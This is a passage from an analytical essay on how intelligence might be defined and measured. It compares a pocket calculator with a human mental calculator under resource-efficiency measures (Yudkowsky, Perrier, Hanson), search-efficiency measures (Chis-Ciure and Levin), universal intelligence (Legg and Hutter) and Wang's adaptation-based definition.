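Dividing by resources doesn't answer the calculator argument when there is only one task. Kurzweil's wording has the same problem unless the goals must be varied, because a calculator makes excellent use of very limited resources to achieve a single goal. Yudkowsky's definition excludes the calculator through the term "cross-domain".

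### Bees, beavers and evolution

Yudkowsky explains this part of the definition with animals and Deep Blue. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither builds what the other does. A person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure to make it stronger. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. If Kasparov had been allowed to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. That would have taken much less optimization than playing well, but Deep Blue could not have foreseen or prevented it.

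Evolution, by contrast, has solved problems in an enormous range of domains, producing both the bee and the beaver, but only by trying things out on real organisms. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky imagines giving human engineers the 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments that evolution might have had, and expects they would make far better products. He also quotes the biologist Cynthia Kenyon, who thought one graduate student could produce things in an hour that evolution could not produce in a billion years. By a measure of intelligence that ignored resources, evolution would look at least as intelligent as the engineers.

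The definition therefore gives plausible results for both the calculator and evolution, but it is less clear how many domains a system needs. Yudkowsky accepts that no system could do well in every possible universe, and mathematicians have proved theorems to that effect. He describes the human domain as something like "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes", which is broad but hard to turn into a test. He doesn't list the domains or say how to weight them, so anyone who wants a numerical score has to choose both the domains and their weights.

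### Joules and dollars

The word "efficient" also leaves open which resource to count, because a system can use little of one and a lot of another. Suppose a human brain runs on 20 watts and a pocket calculator on a thousandth of a watt. These are rough assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. Shukla's brain would use about 310 joules in 15.5 seconds (a joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second), and the calculator would use a ten-thousandth of a joule in its tenth of a second. The calculator would get about three million times as many bits per joule as Shukla, compared with 155 times as many per second.

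But someone has to press the keys, and entering two eight-digit numbers, the multiplication sign and the equals sign takes 18 keystrokes, or nine seconds at two keystrokes a second. If the user's brain also runs on 20 watts, the user and the calculator together use about 180 joules. Shukla uses 1.7 times as much.

Money makes the choice of what to count even more important. Assume that a person's time costs $20 an hour, that a calculator costs $10 to make, and that designing it cost $10 million. At that hourly rate, Shukla's practice would cost $150,000 if it took 7,500 hours. The table leaves out the calculator's user and gives the cost of one product under different ways of charging for all this:

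| What the cost includes | Person | Calculator | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person's time and the calculator's electricity | 8.6 cents | Almost nothing | Calculator |
| Also making the calculator, which does ten products | 8.6 cents | $1 | Person |
| Also all the design work and all the practice, for ten products each | $15,000 | $1 million | Person |
| The same costs, but with the practice spread over 100,000 products and the design over a million calculators that each do a million products | $1.59 | 0.002 cents | Calculator |

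Performance is the same in every row. The ranking changes because the resources for design and practice are spent once, so the amount per product depends on how many products follow. It makes sense to consider expected use when deciding whether to buy a calculator, but it seems odd that selling more calculators would make each one more intelligent.

### Who pays for the design?

*Measuring Optimization Power* discusses a similar problem with Deep Blue. Its programmers did their work once, and all its later games followed from that work, but the machine had to search for good moves in every game. Yudkowsky suggests that when people see an obvious program that could solve many problems, all the solutions together impress them no more than writing the program does. By this standard, the calculator's millionth multiplication deserves no further credit, and most of the credit for the first belongs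 to its engineers and whoever invented the method.

This matches how most people feel about calculators. But Shukla presumably learned methods from other people too, and if borrowed methods don't count, very little of what anyone does would count as intelligent. Yudkowsky also mentions that intelligence could be measured by how much prior thinking it would take to get the same result with the same resources or fewer. A system would then score higher if it were harder to design another that did as well with no more resources. Nobody has a practical unit for that kind of thinking.

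In February 2026, an interviewer asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about AI's use of electricity. Altman replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He counted 20 years of food, then added the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. A human body uses about 100 watts, which comes to about 17,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years.

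Altman thought the fair comparison was between the energy a person and a trained AI system each use to answer a question, and that AI had probably caught up by that measure. In 2025 he had put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which a 20-watt brain uses in about a minute. ChatGPT would therefore be more efficient on questions that take a person longer than that, provided its answers were as good. But the 0.34 watt-hour estimate is older than GPT-5, and, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, energy use depends on the query.

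A comparison can reasonably include training for both sides or for neither. Evolution is harder to include sensibly. The engineers who designed the calculator had the same ancestors as Shukla, and so did the people who wrote the text that ChatGPT learned from. If evolution counts towards the resources Shukla used, it should count towards the machines' resources too. Adding the same huge amount to both sides brings their ratio close to one, so a measure that included evolution would barely distinguish a calculator from a person, or a good calculator from a bad one.

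### When cheapness beats breadth

So far breadth has kept the calculator out, and the resource ratio has let it back in only on single tasks. But a calculator is so cheap to run that it can win even when the measure includes many tasks. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, proposes a measure that makes this easy to see:

Φ = P ÷ I, where I = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here P is the power a system uses, in watts, and I is its intelligence. To get I, an evaluator gives the system a score pᵢ between 0 and 1 on each task, multiplies each score by a weight wᵢ for the task's difficulty, and adds the results. A lower Φ means the system uses less power per unit of intelligence.

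If ten tasks have a weight of 0.1 each, a person who can do all of them has an intelligence of 1 and, with a 20-watt brain, uses 20 watts per unit of intelligence. The calculator does one task perfectly and fails the other nine, so its intelligence is 0.1. It uses a thousandth of a watt, or 0.01 watts per unit, so by this measure it is 2,000 times as efficient as the person. With equal weights, the person would be more efficient only if the list had more than 20,000 tasks and the calculator could still do only one of them.

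Perrier accepts that specialised systems can be more efficient at the expense of flexibility, and that more general ones may need more energy. This trade-off is useful to hardware designers, but it means that watts per unit of intelligence can't stand in for intelligence itself. A defender of Yudkowsky's definition has to require breadth before measuring efficiency, rather than just average performance across domains and divide by the resources used.

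Most of Perrier's paper is about the lowest possible value of Φ. It relies on Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_BT ln 2 joules of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, clearing a 53-bit answer to make room for the next one therefore releases at least 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The calculator in the example uses over 600 trillion times that much energy for each product, and Shukla's brain uses about three million times as much as the calculator.

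To get from bits to intelligence, Perrier assumes that a system's intelligence is at most α times the number of irreversible operations it performs, such as erasing a bit. This gives a lower limit:

Φ ≥ (k_BT ln 2) × F ÷ (α × τ)

F is the extra energy that real hardware wastes, and τ is the time the system spends on the work. Engineers can lower the limit by wasting less energy or by getting more useful thinking out of each operation. Perrier argues that planning involves merging or discarding possible futures, which can't be undone without using energy, but says it is unclear how generally the link between intelligence and irreversible operations holds. Perrier also doesn't give a value for α, so the formula can't yet be used to work out how close a particular machine is to the limit.

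### Hanson's production function

The economist Robin Hanson rejected the division soon after Yudkowsky proposed it. Hanson argued that "dividing by the resources used" makes little sense, and recommended a production function, the tool economists use to describe how a factory's output depends on its labour, machines and materials. For a mind it might look like this:

output on a task = f(time, energy, memory, experience; features of the system)

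Doubling a system's resources rarely doubles its output. A single ratio of output to resources therefore usually can't show how much the output would increase with a little more of one input while the others stay the same, or with a change in the system's design.

The production function handles the calculator well. A brain's 20 watts could run 20,000 of the calculators in the example, which would do a huge number of multiplications but still could not find a typo or plan a trip. On nearly every task, the calculator's output stays at zero however much power, time or memory anyone adds. Dividing by a thousandth of a watt hides this, because it makes a system look good for not using resources it couldn't have used anyway. One reader of the exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky suggested including "scalability" in the measure, meaning how well a mind can use extra resources.

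Yudkowsky conceded much of the objection. He called the division "handwaving" and said he had mainly wanted people to pay attention to resources. He actually had in mind an order in which a system ranks higher if it performs better with the same resources. He thought the order might be only partial, so that some pairs of systems would have no ranking. On this version, the person beats the calculator at most tasks, the calculator wins at arithmetic, and there need not be an overall winner.

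Yudkowsky was not convinced that production functions would do better. Economists can add up different inputs because markets give them prices, but he objected that this "just palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds". Someone still has to decide what each input is worth, and market prices don't help measure the intelligence of the whole economy. Many mental inputs and outputs also can't replace one another. If a writer draws on a thousand memories to produce one essay, it is hard to say how much of a resource the writer has used.

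Hanson recognised some of these difficulties from the start. Using a production function requires grouping many different tasks and inputs into a manageable number and deciding which of a system's features count as its intelligence. Hanson considered it hard even to study how people's output varies with their IQ, which researchers have done. Yudkowsky asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund, and added that such data cover only differences among humans.

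So a production function describes a system better than a ratio does, but it is not a score. It can show a buyer or designer where the system's abilities increase with resources and where they stop increasing. Someone who wants to know which of two systems is more intelligent still has to choose the tasks and the resource budget.

### Power and frugality

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought a measure of intelligence shouldn't count resources at all. One argued that people would call a supercomputer that thinks at the level of a third grader more intelligent than a phone that thinks at the level of a second grader with a thousandth of the resources. In ordinary English, this reader said, intelligence means mental power and has nothing to do with efficiency. Another pointed out that if every resource counts, an AI system could never become more intelligent by adding hardware, and bacteria might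 rank as smarter than people, since they do very little but also use very little.

Yudkowsky's answer was to keep two quantities, using "optimization power" for a system's raw impact and "intelligence" for how well it uses its resources. This is consistent, but the readers seem right about how people ordinarily use the word "intelligence". People don't think a student is less intelligent for having a large brain or eating a lot. The phone is better designed and may be the more impressive piece of engineering, but the supercomputer would be more help with third-grade homework.

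The case for counting resources is stronger when they are outside the system. Hanson asked how optimization power differs from wealth, which also helps people achieve unlikely goals. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now bring about outcomes that Einstein could not, but is no more intelligent. Counting the money as a resource separates the idiot's wealth from his intelligence. If a measure counted only external resources, such as a bank account, and not internal ones, such as a brain, it could credit a supercomputer for its processors without crediting the idiot for the money. It is less clear whether a rented data centre or a pocket calculator should count as internal or external.

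A different objection is that "efficient" is unnecessary because any resource limit that matters can be part of the goal. If the goal is to find the right product within 20 seconds, a slow method fails and needs no further penalty. Commenters on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) disagreed over whether Yudkowsky's formula already works this way. Critics had complained that, because the formula doesn't count time or computation, the best method will usually be to try every possibility. The reply was that the formula already includes resources such as processor time and memory implicitly, since a system that spends too long calculating will not achieve its goal.

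The reply works when the situation imposes a limit. In a contest, for example, an exhaustive search through 10¹⁶ products would not finish in time. But under a 20-second limit, Shukla and the calculator score the same, because both finish within it, however much electricity each uses. To distinguish them, the goal must specify how much to penalize each second and joule used. The production function required the same decision about how to weigh resources. Adding these penalties also makes it harder to compare systems with different goals, because a system whose goal doesn't penalize electricity use would lose nothing by wasting it.

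### How much better than chance?

Another way to avoid the plain ratio is to compare a system with blind search. Yudkowsky gave an example of two minds, one of which achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion operations and the other 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably better designed. Comparing each mind with random guessing supports him. A 40-bit result takes about 2⁴⁰ guesses, or 1.1 trillion, so if each guess takes one operation, the first mind needs almost as many operations as guessing does. An 80-bit result takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ guesses, which is some 600 billion times as many operations as the second mind needs.

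Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, use this kind of comparison to measure intelligence in living things, including ones without brains. Their measure, which they call search efficiency, is

K = log₁₀(cost of a random search ÷ cost of the system's own search)

The resource measured can be time, energy or anything else the search uses up. A system with a K of 0 does no better than chance, and each additional point is a tenfold increase in efficiency.

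The first example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food. An amoeba wandering at random would need about 17,500 seconds to travel ten times its own length, while one following the trail takes about 100. This gives a K of about 2.2, meaning the amoeba is 150 to 200 times faster than chance. A different standard formula for random movement would halve the 17,500 seconds and reduce K to about 1.9.

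Their other example is a flatworm whose head disintegrates in water containing barium chloride. Within 37 days, the worm grows a new head that tolerates the chemical, and about 2,700 of its genes change in activity. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to find the right combination of ten of these genes, out of about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possibilities. Even with 100,000 stem cells each trying a new combination every 30 hours, a random search would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. The worm's K is therefore about 21, or 70 bits.

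The paper describes this figure as a conservative minimum, but it depends heavily on the assumption that only one combination works. If one in a trillion combinations worked, K would drop to about 9. The worm also inherited its responses to stress, and the 37 days don't include the time evolution took to produce them, which again raises the question of whether to count the resources used to produce the design. The paper itself describes K as "only as good as the null model", meaning the random search that serves as the baseline.

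The calculator scores quite differently on K than on a plain ratio, because the random search has to use the same operations as the system, with the same resources spent on each. Suppose Shukla could write down a random 16-digit number every five seconds and a calculator could generate one every hundredth of a second. Guessing the product would take Shukla about 5 × 10¹⁶ seconds and the calculator 10¹⁴. Comparing these times with the time each actually needs gives K values of 15.5 for Shukla and 15 for the calculator. The calculator's speed no longer helps much, because it would also guess quickly.

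Measuring results against the resources spent removes the calculator's huge lead but doesn't make it unintelligent. Its K is about 13 points higher than the amoeba's, even though the amoeba can do many things that a calculator can't. The flatworm, which is scored on growing a head, has a higher K than both Shukla and the calculator. Chis-Ciure and Levin want to put amoebas, flatworms and animal brains on the same scale, but they insist that K is meaningful only within a clearly defined problem, with its own possible states, moves and goals. Their examples come from different problems, so to compare the systems overall, someone would have to test them on a common range of problems and decide how much each problem counts.

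## Success across many environments, whatever the resources

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a common range of problems that includes every environment a computer could simulate. Simpler environments count for more, and a system's score is its weighted success across all of them. The score doesn't depend on human performance or on the time, memory and energy the system uses.

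They wanted to compare things as different as dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, and thought human tests were a poor model for this. An IQ score ranks a person within a group. A similar ranking of machines would mean little, because some machines perform many orders of magnitude better than others and the group changes whenever new technology arrives. Success on a human test, like skill at multiplication, is also weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person. A program might get a respectable IQ score by combining separate routines for number series, shapes and analogies, yet be almost useless outside the test, as a calculator is outside arithmetic.

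### Building the formula

Legg and Hutter condensed ten definitions of intelligence, most of them by psychologists, into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent is the system being tested. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Rewards replace instructions because nobody can explain a task in words to a dog or to a machine that lacks language.

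In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A right guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, another guess may be better, and an intelligent agent would eventually notice and switch.

Which of two agents earns more total reward can depend on when we stop counting. Suppose a hasty agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a turn, while a patient one explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 a turn. After 100 turns the hasty agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by about 900 to 936. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by admitting only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. How much early success counts then depends on the environment. The agent's expected total reward,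 V(π, μ), is therefore a number from 0 to 1, where π is the agent and μ the environment.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward people for using this principle. When a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those numbers and gives 58.

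To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ). This is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on some chosen computer, which they call the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, and the agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum over all computable environments:

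Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

A complex environment can be easy. It may behave intricately and still give the full reward whatever the agent does. The weights depend only on complexity because they are meant to favour agents that expect simple patterns. Some theorems show that no system can outdo the others over all possible problems, but they assume that every problem counts equally, so they do not apply to the formula, which uses unequal weights.

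### The calculator against a mediocre all-rounder

A simplified example with three environments shows how the formula scores a calculator. The complexities and success rates are illustrative, and real programs for such environments would be much longer.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Calculator's success | All-rounder's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two numbers | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
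| Alternate between two buttons | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Find the way out of a maze | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.25** | **0.28** |

The all-rounder wins although it is mediocre at everything. Multiplication is a simple environment, since its rules fit into a short program, and in this example nothing has a higher weight. The calculator loses because it covers so few environments, and would lose by more if the table had further rows that it couldn't do. (Giving it zero for the others is a little harsh, since any agent picks up some reward by luck.)

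The calculator's speed wouldn't raise its score. V can't exceed 1, so the formula caps the score, as Hendrycks and colleagues' test does. The environment also waits for each action, so a correct product earns the same reward after 22 milliseconds as after the 15.5 seconds Shukla took.

Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, their example of a narrow system, would score below a crude learner. The learner keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action, usually repeats whatever has worked best, and acts at random 10% of the time. It would score higher because it picks up some of the regularities in most environments, while Deep Blue picks up none outside chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest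 expected future reward.

Nobody knows how people would score on this scale. Legg and Hutter expect them to do well in very simple environments. But much of the brain is specialised for human senses, so they suggest people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. A measure without a human baseline can produce such a result, which could be evidence either that the measure is flawed or that people are less intelligent than we think.

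### A rat with human abilities

Several of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected mention limited resources, including Kurzweil's and that of the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter consider such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limited computation is unavoidable, every real agent already works under it, so the definition need not mention it. If the limits are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful model of computation, and a definition that required limited resources would wrongly deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

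They add an argument much like the one about the supercomputer and the phone. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

The rat is a good argument against dividing results by resources, because doing so would put it far ahead of a human with the same abilities, and we give no extra credit for using fewer resources. But the example leaves open whether a test should have limits. To compare their abilities, an examiner has to give them both problems to solve and can't wait forever for the answers. A rat that needed forty years for a problem that takes a person ten minutes would not have human abilities in any ordinary sense. The examiner can give both of them ten minutes without taking the size of their brains into account.

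The imagined computers also count against a definition that requires scarce resources, as Wang's seems to, although Wang rejects this argument. A definition based on how much a system can do in an hour avoids the problem, since the computers would score highest on it.

The claim that limits are superfluous also has a gap. It would hold if the environments enforced limits, but this formula lets an agent take as long as it likes over each move. An agent that takes a billion years per move can score as well as one that takes a second. Legg and Hutter could correctly reply that no such agent will ever exist, but then the formula gives its highest scores to purely hypothetical agents.

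They call getting the most intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of AI research, but they deny that this ratio is intelligence itself. Their measure leaves out computation but does account for experience, because an agent that learns from fewer turns will usually collect more of the available reward.

### Computing the score

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and the sum has infinitely many terms, so nobody can calculate Υ. Legg and Hutter reply that they have offered a definition, and that a test can approximate it. They compare their definition with that of randomness. A sequence is random, roughly, if it has no regularity of any kind, and no one can check for every kind. Statisticians check for many and accept that they may have missed one. If they instead defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all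 despite having an obvious pattern.

This seems a fair defence of the definition, but approximating it is hard. The obvious method is to generate environments at random, with simple ones coming up more often, and average the agent's results. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, calculate that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for everything more interesting. Many of the simple environments are also useless as tests, for example because they give the same reward forever. An agent that was brilliant at hard problems but careless with trivial ones would score badly.

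In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo had already devised a more modest test, the C-test, which asks people to continue series of letters. In the series a, d, g, j, the answer is m. He measured each question's difficulty with a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. People's results correlated closely with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But the questions require no planning or action, and other researchers later showed that a fairly simple program could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this as a sign that the C-test covers only part of intelligence.

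### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. On a machine with a built-in instruction for multiplying, the multiplication environment needs a shorter program. If that environment's complexity in the toy example fell from 2 bits to 1, its weight would double to 0.5. The calculator would then score 0.5 and the all-rounder 0.41, reversing their ranking.

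By a well-known theorem, switching from one universal computer to another changes the complexity of anything by at most the length of a translation program that lets one imitate the other. In sequence prediction, this adds a limited number of mistakes, which matter less as the sequence continues. But complexity is in the exponent in the formula for Υ, so even a ten-bit translation program can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

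Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. In one environment, an agent gets the full reward forever if its first action is A, and never gets any reward if it is B. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that starts with A then scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts with B scores below 0.001, however they behave afterwards. If AIXI starts with B, it scores close to the bottom, even though it is supposed to be the most intelligent agent possible.

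Leike and Hutter also proved that any agent following a computable rule can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the right reference machine is chosen. This includes a calculator, and even an agent that does nothing. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

One reply is that these machines are absurd, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. In 2007, Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that changing the machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple, and found that their simple example agents kept much the same order under natural choices of machine.

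But no one had a satisfactory account of what makes a machine "natural". One attempt looked for the machines that others could imitate most easily, and failed because the calculation never settles on an answer. Another idea is to require a short program for translating to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), published a year after Leike and Hutter's paper, offers no better account and confirms that AIXI can have no equivalent of the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity.

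The 2015 result shows what could happen with a badly chosen machine, but it doesn't show that two sensible choices would disagree much. A calculator would probably score low on any sensible machine. But the ranking of two systems with similar scores may depend on the machine. The measure is absolute because its formula doesn't refer to people, but people still have to choose the machine, which sets the weights.

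### The anytime test

The third complaint is that the formula ignores time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that it rates a very slow agent as highly as a very quick one that gets the same result. They also point out that leaving time out makes intelligence look easier to build than it is, because a program could try every possibility. They propose a test that works for any system at any speed. An examiner can stop it at any moment, but the score becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

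They first redefine an environment's complexity as the length of its program plus the logarithm of its longest response time, counted in computing steps. With logarithms to base 2, a 20-bit program that takes up to 1,024 steps to respond has a complexity of 30 bits. This keeps the test from spending hours on an environment that is slow to reply, but it doesn't limit how long the agent can take. Legg and Hutter had suggested something similar for a practical test.

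Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also exclude environments in which the agent reaches a point where nothing it does can affect its rewards. The remaining environments must be balanced, meaning that rewards run from −1 to 1 and an agent acting at random averages zero. In one example, a white ball and a black ball appear in two of three cells, and a robot presses one of three buttons. It gains a point for pressing the button under the white ball and loses one for pressing the button under the black ball. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball never is, so a robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5. A robot that always presses the second button, or always the third, averages −0.25, and one that presses at random averages zero. A robot that looks at the balls before choosing could get 1 every time.

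The test limits agents by time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain in their slides that each environment lasts for a fixed period instead of a fixed number of turns. A quick agent gets more turns, so it can explore more and make more use of what it learns. If rewards were always positive, a fast machine pressing buttons at random would accumulate them through speed alone. In a balanced environment, its gains and losses cancel out on average however many buttons it presses, so its speed helps it little.

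A fast agent could still act at random until it happened to be ahead, then stop to keep its lead. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prevented this by combining rewards over time in a way that gives no advantage to stopping early or delaying. Trivial environments also carried too much weight, so they made the test adaptive, with its difficulty depending on how well the agent has been doing.

The anytime test is compatible with what the rat example shows. If the rat and the human respond equally well in the same period, they get the same score, regardless of how much their brains weigh or how much energy they use. A calculator would do well in an environment about multiplication, but in other environments its speed would only let it give irrelevant answers more often.

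The length of the period still matters. An agent that makes cautious early gains can be ahead of one that spends its first minutes exploring after a minute, but behind it after an hour. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge that it is hard to know how long to give an unfamiliar agent. They also note that environments containing other intelligent agents would almost never come up because they take such long programs to describe, so the test would include hardly any social problems, even though it is meant for humans as well as machines. The test also still depends on the choice of reference machine, though they expect this to matter less as the number of environments grows. In 2010 they were still building an approximation of the test and had not yet tried it on people, animals or AI systems.

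### Agents inside their environment

Another fix is to have the world impose the resource limits. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) observe that a machine built to match AIXI would compute forever and never act. Such a machine would be useless even though it would have the highest Υ.

Orseau and Ring first borrow an idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in 1995 proposed judging a program by how well it does on a particular computer. The computer runs the program for a short time at each turn, perhaps a hundredth of a second, and carries out a default action if the program has no action ready by then. The best agent is the program that gets the best results under these conditions. Orseau and Ring add a limit on memory and average the results over many possible environments, as Legg and Hutter do.

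This still treats the agent's computer as something outside the world, which the world can't slow down, alter or break. So they go further and have the environment run the agent's program. The agent is then just a part of the world's state, and its thinking is one of the things that happen there. If h is the history so far and h′ is that history with one more step added, the value of a situation is

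V(h) = Σ ρ(h′ | h) × [γ × u(h′) + V(h′)]

The sum covers everything that could happen next. ρ is the probability of each possibility, according to the best available account of how the world works. The designer chooses u, which rates how good each history is from 0 to 1, and γ, which sets how much each moment counts. The best agent is the starting program with the highest V.

The formula has no time limit for the agent, because the world determines how much the agent can compute before something else happens. The only explicit limit is the maximum length of the starting program, which Orseau and Ring describe as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write.

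They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern that serves as its heart, and it scores 1 for every step the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders drift across the grid and can destroy the heart, so the agent has to detect them and either move away or block them. The scoring rule needs no explicit deadline, because an agent that works out the perfect defence too late will already be dead.

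This comes close to making Legg and Hutter right that a definition doesn't need resource limits, because here the environment enforces them, which it didn't do in the 2007 formula. However, the designer must specify both the world and the goal. Orseau and Ring allow for uncertainty about the world by letting ρ cover many possible environments, but u expresses a single goal. A calculator could again do extremely well if u rewarded only correct products and nothing in the world interfered with it. It couldn't rank high on Legg and Hutter's measure because the measure was so broad, and that breadth came partly from having a different goal in each environment.

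A rat with human abilities would get no bonus for its smaller brain in such a world, unless the brain's size affected how well the rat achieved its goal, as it might if food were scarce.

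## Adapting with too little knowledge and time

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang of Temple University defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter wanted to keep such scarcity out of the definition.

The idea comes from comparing conventional software with how people handle everyday problems. To solve a problem with a conventional program, programmers need a precise statement of the problem, an algorithm that solves it, and enough time and memory to run the algorithm. Someone choosing a career or calming an angry customer has none of these and has to do the best they can. Wang suggests that the ability to do this is what we mean by intelligence.

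### Three requirements

Wang calls a system's knowledge sufficient when it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and its resources sufficient when it can carry out that procedure. An intelligent system has to cope with insufficient knowledge and resources, which Wang breaks down into three requirements.

It must be *finite*. Every physical machine has limited speed and memory, but Wang means that the system has to manage its own limits. People do this partly by forgetting most of what they see and hear. NARS, a reasoning system that Wang designed around the definition, also forgets. An ordinary computer does not manage its limits. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* points out that when the disk is full, the user has to decide what to delete.

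It must work in *real time*. New tasks can turn up at any moment, and each has a time limit, so a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late. A program that takes three seconds to solve a problem has no answer after two seconds and no better one after seven. Someone who had only a few seconds for the sample problem from Memoriad could multiply 80 million by 45 million and say "about 3,600 trillion", which is within 2% of the right answer, then improve on it if they had another minute.

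It must also be *open*, meaning that nothing restricts the content of what others can tell it or ask it to do. The form can be restricted, so a person who understands only English still qualifies. A new receptionist can adjust when told that yesterday's instructions were wrong, and can at least attempt a job that nobody mentioned at the interview. A ticket machine can do neither, and Wang says most existing AI systems also reject information that conflicts with what they already have, or tasks beyond their current abilities.

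These requirements describe a system's overall situation. People have ample knowledge and time for adding two and two, but Wang doesn't think they need intelligence for such tasks. Wang says the shortage of knowledge and time exists at the start of work, when the system has no procedure it can rely on and no time to consider every possibility. This is Wang's reply to the objection that any system that solves a problem must have had enough knowledge and resources to do so.

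### Limited but sufficient

A calculator's resources are limited but sufficient. The HP-35 is a very small computer, but it has a procedure for every calculation it accepts, and enough time and memory to finish. The user can't enter any other kind of problem with its keys. If someone tries to divide by zero, it signals an error, and the user has to decide what to do next.

Wang's view differs in this way from bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's theory that people with limited time and information make reasonable choices rather than perfect ones. Wang points out that a system could satisfy Simon's theory trivially by accepting only tasks within its abilities, as a calculator does.

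In the 2006 book chapter *A New Approach Toward AI*, Wang divides systems by how their behavior changes. An instinctive system always behaves in the same way, an erratic one changes for reasons unrelated to its experience, and an adaptive one changes according to its experience. A calculator is instinctive. Many calculators have a memory key, so the same key press can give different results on different days, but storing a number doesn't make the calculator any better at arithmetic. Wang concludes that traditional computer systems in general "have no intelligence", however useful they are.

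Wang doesn't mean this as a criticism. If the environment never changes, an instinctive system is usually more reliable and efficient than an adaptive one, whose flexibility can only introduce mistakes. He agrees with Hofstadter that a "reliable but mindless" machine is the better choice for a job like addition. If the environment changes completely at random, neither kind of system works. Intelligence helps only when the environment changes slowly enough for a system to learn from it.

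### A flat line

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, expresses the verdict mathematically. S(t) is a system's problem-solving ability at time t, and S′(t) is the rate at which that ability changes. For a conventional program,

S(t) = c and S′(t) = 0

where c is a constant. Wang calls S(t) skill, and thinks S′(t) is closer to what people mean by intelligence. Suppose a child can solve none of 100 multiplication problems at the age of six and 90 of them at ten. The child has gained 22.5 problems a year on average. A calculator solves all 100 at the start and all 100 four years later, so it has gained nothing. A faster calculator has a higher line on the graph, but the line is just as flat.

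Skill is still good evidence of intelligence in people, because all babies start with similar abilities. The original IQ score relied on this. It divided a child's mental age by their actual age, so a ten-year-old with an IQ of 120 had learned as much as a typical twelve-year-old. But engineers can build abilities into a machine that a person would have to learn, so a single high score doesn't show whether the machine has learned anything.

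The slope depends on the tasks, though. Shukla can't have much room left to improve at multiplication, so the slope there must be near zero, but nobody would conclude that Shukla has become less intelligent. To avoid implying that, S(t) has to cover unfamiliar tasks as well, and someone has to choose them.

Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* suggests scoring a system by the share of comparable systems it surpasses, so a system more intelligent than three of four others would score 0.75. This relative score needs no human baseline, but it would change whenever someone added a system to the group.

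### Skills and what acquires them

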